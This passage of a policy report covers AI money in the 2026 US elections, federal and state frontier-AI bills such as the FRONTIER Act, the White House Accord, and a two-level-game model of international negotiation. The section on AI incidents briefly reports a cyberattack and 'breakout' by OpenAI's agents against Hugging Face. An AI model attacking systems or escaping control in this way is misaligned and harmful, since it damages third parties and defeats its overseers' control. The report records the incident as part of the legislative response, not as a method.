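According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the AI industry borrowed this plan of building a very large fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules, and giving generously to allies in both parties. But crypto had faced no rival with comparable money. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, expected whichever AI network won to use its victories as "sort of a threat" to other candidates. Each network therefore had a reason to deny the other a well-publicized win, even in a race it would otherwise have ignored.

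### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants a single, light set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its founding donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First to oppose it (Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). Meta has its own super PACs, which work on state elections. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

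| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

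Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Smaller donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected a common belief that the first gift was election money, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July that it gave both sums only for public education and policy work. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

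The networks' own totals are larger than the sums in public filings. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. Some of the rest presumably went to its other arms, and its nonprofit does not have to name donors. Public First's $63 million is also its own figure. White's tracker, which Stan cites, counts $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks' totals add up to more, $117 million, probably because they include state races and issue advertising that the tracker omits.

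### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its main target. By 19 February the group had spent $1.1 million on attacks, and Public First's Democratic arm was responding with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan puts the final sums at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Other counts of the combined spending range from $21.3 million (Sledge, using FEC records) to $27 million (Rogelberg, 2026).

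On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. The simplest explanation is that the attacks worked, but Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argues that they helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start and that the money changed little.

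Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, so money alone does not explain the result. Calvin's account is also incomplete, because Bores rose in the polls while Public First was spending millions to promote him. The rise could have come from ordinary advertising as well as anger at the attacks. The favourite's victory is consistent with two large campaigns roughly cancelling each other out.

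Nor did the primary show whether voters care about AI safety. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. A voter who wanted strict rules for AI could choose either man. In his victory speech, Lasher mocked the "two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the seat. (That was loose, because Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections and the OpenAI money came from Brockman personally.)

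The attack had mixed results as a deterrent. A cautious legislator might notice only that someone who wrote a frontier AI law faced an $8 million campaign and lost. But Leading the Future did not celebrate, and the contest helped its rivals raise money. On 30 June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million in all, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, and its organisers credited the backlash, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. By mid-October Conway had said he would not donate again, and Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

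### What campaign money buys

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that its average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is about zero. They found larger effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party. Television advertising seems to do somewhat better. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that it changes votes, and more so for lower offices than for president. The effect can fade quickly. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly placed a Texas governor's advertisements in 2006, most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

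A 1% shift in the vote would therefore be quite a good result for a super PAC in a general election, but it is a more modest assumption in a primary. Leading the Future seems to have reasoned the same way. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought money did more to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told him that the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become, but the research would have supported the same choice anyway.

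Large spending on contested seats was rare and mostly failed. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against Flint.

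Public First did better with Democrats. It spent money backing Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI act, and both won seats in the House. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She won her primary narrowly enough that the money may have helped. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a Republican contest for the state Senate in June after campaigning against AI super PACs and refusing to give way to the White House over his AI transparency bill.

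The networks' win rates, about 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, are weak evidence of either's influence. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it, though it may have gained access to them. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had an advocacy group ask congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that the people coming were donors.

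Spending money on a candidate does not guarantee that the candidate will agree with the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But donors need much less from the politicians they support to block a law than to pass one.

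### The candidates' AI Pact

Safety advocates also tried to use the election without buying advertisements. The AI Pact, published in August 2026, was a set of five public promises for candidates. Signatories promised to press for mandatory safety reviews of AI models, support a dividend for workers from AI's profits, and ensure that people and companies can sue over harms that models cause. They also promised to seek an end to tax breaks and secret deals for data centres, and limits on the centres' energy use. The pact's founders came from the Political Integrity Project, which runs a similar pledge about money in politics. They wrote the promises after talking to AI safety groups and others working on legislation, and a progressive political committee funded the pact.

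More than 15 candidates had signed within weeks. All were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, although the founders said Republicans were welcome. At least two signatories won. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governor's race, and Will Lawrence, who had also called for a pause in AI development, won a House seat in Michigan.

A pledge like this could influence lawmakers because it gives voters who care about AI an easy way to identify a friendly candidate and makes a later retreat embarrassing. It is more specific than the statement that ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign. But Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, described the text as a minimum. It doesn't call for a moratorium on data centres, partly because several unions want the construction jobs, and "safety reviews" could mean anything from a brief test to a licence. The signatories' victories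 don't show that the pledge won votes, because Hinojosa and Lawrence had both campaigned hard on data centres and were Democrats in a very good year for their party.

The pact also shows that advocates for the same cause can end up on opposite sides of a race. Osborn's opponent in Nebraska was Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who has spoken up for AI safety. Public First planned to run advertisements supporting Ricketts.

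### The November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30, their first majority since 2011, according to Lau and colleagues.

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. The 56% isn't comparable with the 2% in the invented district, which counts only voters for whom AI determines the vote. The 56% can include loyal Democrats who called AI a major factor but would have voted Democratic anyway. Respondents could also name many major factors, because the question didn't make them choose. HR NEWS noted just before the election that in polls voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

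The question also joined AI to data centres, which raise different worries. Dozens of places voted on local measures to restrict data centres, and nearly all the measures passed. Stan counts 40 defeats for data centres in 41 votes, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. Voters had reasons unrelated to frontier models, such as electricity bills, water and farmland. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. That is plausible, but this anxiety is different from the fear of losing control of AI, which is what worries safety groups most. Someone with that fear might even see little point in a local ban, because the company can build in the next county.

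Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements attacking technology companies in 136 races for federal office or governor, compared with two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The group, which campaigns against the large technology firms, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message without testing it first. This is decent evidence that the message helped Democrats. But the advertisements most often connected technology firms with the cost of living or with corruption in Washington, and only some warned about AI's dangers.

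AI was also only one of many things working against Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a strong national swing that gave Democrats victories in places they had not expected to win. Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto industry had helped to defeat two years earlier, unseated a Republican in Ohio after campaigning on unease about data centres, but he might have won on the national swing alone. A better test would be to compare, relative to their party's usual vote, Democrats who campaigned on AI safety with Democrats in similar districts who did not.

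Lawmakers may still act on the exit poll, whatever it measured. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects lawmakers to be "much more frightened" of voters on AI than of the industry's money. If he is right, the elections have made it politically safer to support AI rules, even if hardly anyone based their vote on frontier models.

### Criticism of the safety side's money

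Leicht wants more political money for AI safety, but thinks that too few organisations control it and that they all reject compromises now because they expect better offers later. In his view, they have also tied themselves to unions and child-safety groups that would never trade state laws for federal audits. He points to the campaign that Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran against Trahan. One of its advertisements ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, and the campaign ignored what the draft would have done for safety. Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, argues that a lawmaker with an unusual idea about frontier models might now expect to be attacked in an advertisement.

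Leicht also sets out the other side's case, which is that Democrats will lead any effort to regulate technology, that no Democrat can build a majority against labour and child-safety groups, and that a single well-funded strategy does more than several weak ones. He replies that this overrates what money can do in a contested race, and the research on persuasion mostly supports him. His warning that AI money was scaring candidates away from the subject has proved less accurate. By November Democrats across the country were campaigning on it, though usually on data centres and corporate power rather than the technical questions he wants them to take up.

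Another worry is dependence on Anthropic. White told WYSU (2026) that the contest between the networks "really mirrors" the company's rivalry with OpenAI. Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the money Public First Action reported in June, and at most two-fifths after its second gift. The company says that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, and that its gifts cannot pay for electioneering.

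That restriction has a limited effect, because a gift that covers staff and policy work frees other donors' money for elections. Public First Action is also a type of nonprofit that can't make politics its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that politics must be less than half of its spending. Each restricted dollar it spends on education could therefore allow it to spend another donor's dollar on campaigning. The group didn't tell Transformer how much of its money it could use in elections, and it doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how independent of Anthropic it is.

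The money may also help turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded to the election results by saying that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and told advocates to build a broad coalition. The argument suits his side, but he is right about the votes. Public First does work with both parties. It has separate super PACs for each and supports Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Some Republican politicians had also begun to act before the vote. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott temporarily halted new data centres, and Attorney General Ken Paxton proposed making data centres liable for chatbots that endanger children. But Abbott lost to Hinojosa, and several of the Republicans whom Public First backed also lost, so those candidates will not be in Congress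 when a bill needs Republican votes.

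## Turning cross-party support into a bill that can pass

Several bills on frontier models have had sponsors from both parties since 2025, but Congress has passed none of them. In mid-September 2026 Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from California, said he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor. A bill's sponsors usually look for a partner in the other party, then narrow the bill and trade concessions until enough members can accept it. The bill must then get through committee, win floor time in both chambers and be signed by the president. AI bills have mostly done well at the early steps, which their sponsors control, but stalled at the later ones, which depend on committee chairs, party leaders and the president.

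### Finding a partner in the other party

*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, 2023) found that members of Congress from 1973 to 2016 who drew a larger share of their co-sponsors from the other party were more effective lawmakers, whether or not their own party held the majority. It measured effectiveness by how many of a member's bills got through each stage from introduction to enactment, with more weight for important bills. Members who co-sponsored the other party's bills also tended to get support in return. But members who are skilled at passing bills may also be better at attracting co-sponsors, so the study can't show that adding a co-sponsor from the other party causes a bill to succeed.

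Harbridge's earlier book, *Is Bipartisanship Dead?* (2015), suggests why a co-sponsor from the other party may not be enough to pass a bill. She found that co-sponsorship across party lines had declined much less than voting across party lines, because leaders increasingly chose to hold votes on bills that divided the parties.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the Great American AI Act, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an AI bill that preempted state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that he has a master's degree in AI and made his fortune in video games, and that Trump has endorsed him several times. Democrat Lori Trahan agreed to join him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities.

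Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed their draft, and they did not have to agree on why. When the six introduced the resulting bill, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised it for sparing start-ups from federal red tape, while Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called frontier AI "a four-alarm fire". Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

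Three sponsors from each party did not guarantee that either party as a whole agreed. Hendrix reported that the leaders of a House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the commission, had previously led a House task force on AI with Obernolte.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The June draft covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. If it had been filed as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, and each could have delayed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was instead split into 11 bills, each sent to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved its share in July. Saxena puts that share at 11 bills too, which may be too high. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills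 for a single floor vote in December.

The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which also narrowed the preemption. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development in general, but the July bill would stop states only from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That would still displace the core of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the June draft's three-year limit on preemption.

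The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier keeps the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
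| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The June draft, like the state laws, put its heaviest duties on developers with $500 million in annual revenue. The new test would also cover a laboratory that has raised and spent billions but has little revenue.

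The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would have to judge whether the framework is good enough, which the Illinois law does not require. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's safeguards are acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model that might speed up medical research could therefore pass despite a considerable risk of disaster. There is no agreed way to calculate either the benefits or the risk. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve them before granting a licence.

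Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that devised this approach to verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But AI developers choose their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. The main check on verifiers would be the threat of losing their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the verifier assessed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix.

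The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that need less computation.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to a federal court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

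This section also protects companies, because federal officials could use no other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had called it a serious problem for the government to act through powers that nobody designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. Safety groups would gain a shutdown power and developers would gain limits on it, so both could support the section without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

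Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but that would not cover a company that breaks its framework without causing an incident.

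### The committee and the rewrite

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary role for the Science Committee. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the original six sponsors and no further action. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November.

By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released a summary of the new version, which would leave stronger state laws in place, require more incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was still not public. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. As of early December, Trahan's version was still a summary and the July bill had not become law. It will lapse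 in January unless Congress passes it first.

The rewrite undoes much of the bargain that brought the two sponsors together. If states can add stricter rules, developers take on the federal duties without getting the uniformity that Obernolte wanted. House Democrats will have enough votes in 2027 to pass the new version alone, but it will still need at least four Republican senators and, without a veto-proof majority, Trump's signature. The change probably makes the bill easier to pass in the House and harder in the Senate. Keeping the old bargain was also risky because many of the unions and civil society groups that Democrats listen to opposed it.

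### Stronger bills and broader support

The other federal proposals range from guidelines to a ban.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main demand | First made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Government testing before release | September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | 4 June 2026, as a draft |
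| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Technical means to shut a system down | 23 July 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban, with a development pause | 3 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | 9 September 2026 |
| Senate talks on catastrophic risk | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D), Thune (R) | Reasonable precautions and government testing | September 2026, with no agreed text |

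The ban is the most ambitious of these and the only one without a Republican lead sponsor. Guidelines are much easier for both parties to accept because they add little cost or legal risk for companies.

The Risk Evaluation Act is a partial exception. It would bar developers from releasing advanced models until they had put them through a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced it, come from opposite parties but agree on this strict rule. However, they don't control the Senate's schedule, and a year later they were still asking leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

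John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, did have that control. This is probably why people who spoke to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, thought the proposal the two were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz described the subject narrowly, as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, but the negotiators were discussing stronger powers than that suggests. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test their products. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. The negotiators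 had not settled how far the government could go in blocking a model or what role the courts would play.

Gold expected a bill as early as the week of 14 September. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not be able to introduce a bill before the election. The election then removed much of the talks' promise, because from January Republicans will no longer set the Senate's schedule or chair its committees. But Thune and Cruz could still help win the Republican votes that a Democratic bill will need.

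### Did the AI incidents open the way for laws?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that major policy changes happen when attention to a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. These moments are brief, so a crisis mostly helps people who have already written their bill.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The Risk Evaluation Act was then more than nine months old, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft five weeks before the attack. The announcement of a model's abilities had prompted Trahan to act before these agents did any harm. The attack gave the sponsors a better argument for a bill they had already mostly written. On the day they introduced the bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the agents' breakout as the kind of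 incident that should not stay secret.

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act the same day, a week after the disclosure. The attack may have prompted them to write the bill, or it may only have determined when they introduced it. The link to the attack is clearer for the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited Hugging Face when they announced it in September. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban six days earlier, before the most prominent insider warnings.

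Those warnings brought a second wave of proposals. In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers promoted new proposals in the days after Coxon's message. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal agency.

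A resignation letter seems to have alarmed more lawmakers than a cyberattack by hundreds of AI agents. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the same article, thought this was because most politicians had never heard from a researcher. The attack may also have made the letter easier to believe, so the two effects are hard to separate.

None of this led to a floor vote. The House had only one week left before its election recess. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel it and vote on AI safeguards, but Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also said existing law gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also linked the lack of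 consensus to his opposition.

Congress has moved faster after other scandals. In 2002 it was unclear whether a bill to reform company accounting would pass the Senate until WorldCom admitted a huge fraud on 25 June. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 less than three weeks later, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on 30 July. As with AI in 2026, a bill was ready before the scandal, but in 2002 the president was willing to sign it. The comparison fits Kingdon's theory fairly well. The AI incidents in 2026 drew attention and some members had bills ready, but the politics were unfavourable. If another incident happened in 2027, Congress would have different leaders but the president would be the same.

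### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the stalled Senate talks, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

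The accord resembles part of the FRONTIER Act without the legal duties. A company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no fine, and the accord gives the government no new power to stop a model. But it took effect without needing 60 votes in the Senate, and it may establish habits that a later law can build on.

An earlier set of voluntary promises had mixed results. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%, and most companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but promises are of limited use to outsiders who can't check them.

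A voluntary agreement can also weaken support for a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) argued that companies regulate themselves partly to head off stricter rules, and do more when the threat of regulation is stronger. On that view, advocates have reason to keep pressing for a law even if they only want companies to honour the agreement.

Outside groups kept pressing. Lau and colleagues report that in November Tech Oversight Project urged Democrats to advance AI legislation. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some of the accord's signatories also wanted more than it contained. OpenAI had asked Congress for national safety rules three weeks before the signing, and two months after the signing Amodei proposed that government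 be able to block unsafe models.

### Why the states got further

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws. They could do so without Republican votes because Democrats controlled both legislative chambers and the governor's office in each state, and none has a rule like the US Senate's 60-vote threshold.

Republicans will sometimes support such a law, as they did in New York. In June 2025 the state Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's milder law, so these Republicans had voted for a stronger bill than the one that will take effect. However, when a bill is certain to pass, voting for it commits a minority-party legislator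 to less than sponsoring it would.

Utah is a better test, because Republicans control its government. Doug Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Republican legislators were evidently willing to consider a law on frontier AI until a Republican president objected. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027, according to Keith.

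State laws can also help a federal bill by giving drafters text to copy and companies a reason to want one national standard. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the June draft borrowed heavily from the three states' laws, with its verification rules closest to the Illinois audit requirements. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* said the draft's appearance soon after the Illinois legislature acted was probably no coincidence. Companies would feel less of this pressure if Congress preempted the state laws, which is one reason for advocates to ask for a strong federal law before giving up the state ones.

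### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

In November 2026, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write and advance AI bills, and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. They would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress.

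A caucus is an informal club, so it can't send a bill to the floor or compel a company to testify. Jennifer Victor and Nils Ringe, in *Bridging the Information Gap* (2013), argue that caucuses are still useful because they connect legislators who would otherwise seldom work together and help them share information. That could help with the problem Kingdon identified, since members who already know one another and have a text ready can act sooner after an incident. A caucus would not settle who controls AI policy in the House, but unlike the select committee that some incoming chairs reportedly oppose, it would not take jurisdiction away from them.

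## How a legislature can influence an international negotiation

Legislators can't negotiate with foreign governments themselves, but they can change what a president or prime minister is able to offer, accept or refuse.

### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam (1988) gives the standard account of a legislature's influence on international negotiations in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. A negotiator plays two games at once, one against a foreign government and one against the domestic bodies that can block a deal. Putnam calls these bodies' approval "ratification", whether it is a Senate vote or a trade union's decision not to strike against an austerity programme.

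A country's win-set is all the agreements that its domestic bodies would approve in a yes-or-no vote. These bodies can't amend the text, because any change reopens the talks with the other side, so they must choose between the deal and no deal. Legislators who can live comfortably without a deal will therefore accept fewer possible agreements.

Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets, the deals each could get approved at home, overlap. A small win-set also makes a negotiator's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes a government that cheats from one that signs in good faith and then can't get the deal approved, and fear of either can stop a negotiation.

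### A worked example

Imagine that countries A and B are negotiating limits on a dangerous technology, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a full ban). A's legislature wants strict limits and would approve anything from 40 to 90. B's legislature would approve anything from 10 to 60. Suppose the negotiators always settle in the middle of the overlap between these ranges.

| A's legislature accepts | B's legislature accepts | Overlap | Result |
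|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90 | 10–60 | 40–60 | 50 |
| 54–90 | 10–60 | 54–60 | 57 |
| 65–90 | 10–60 | none | no agreement |
| 65–90 | 10–75 | 65–75 | 70 |

In the second row, A's legislature raises its minimum from 40 to 54, and the result moves 7 points in its favour. A's negotiator can now truthfully say that anything weaker would fail at home. In the third row, the legislature sets its minimum too high and gets nothing. The same minimum succeeds in the fourth row because B's legislature has become more willing to accept limits, perhaps after an accident.

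If A's minimum is *a* and B's maximum is *b*, the result is (*a* + *b*)/2 as long as *a* is no greater than *b*. Each extra point that A's legislature demands therefore gains A half a point until *a* exceeds *b*, when there is no agreement. But A's legislators rarely know *b*. Suppose they know only that it is between 50 and 70, with every value equally likely. A minimum of 50 always produces a deal, at 55 on average. A minimum of 60 produces a deal only half the time, at 62.5 on average. If no deal counts as 0, the higher minimum averages only about 31 overall.

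American negotiators used this tactic in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that a treaty on the Panama Canal would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The tactic may not work often. In *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a book of case studies that Putnam co-edited, Peter Evans concluded that leaders seldom deliberately limited what they could agree to, and seldom gained much by doing so.

The example also leaves out the negotiator's own wishes. If A's president will accept nothing above 45, the first row still allows a deal between 40 and 45. Once the legislature insists on 54, no deal is possible, even though both legislatures would approve anything from 54 to 60. Something like this happened to the Treaty of Versailles. Putnam cites evidence that about 80% of the Senate would have approved it in 1919 with reservations that Britain and France could accept, but President Woodrow Wilson rejected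 those reservations. Pressure for strict terms is therefore most useful to a leader who already wants a deal. A reluctant leader may give way if rejecting a popular agreement would threaten their hold on office, but a foreign government that knows this can hold out for better terms.

Disagreement inside a government can also help produce an agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Jimmy Carter agreed to free American oil prices. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it adopted without foreign pressure. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant and, in the words of his advisers, "let himself be pushed". Legislators who want an agreement can sometimes act as such a faction.

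### From letters to a refusal to ratify

The table lists Congress's main instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What it does | Does it bind a US president? |
|---|---|---|
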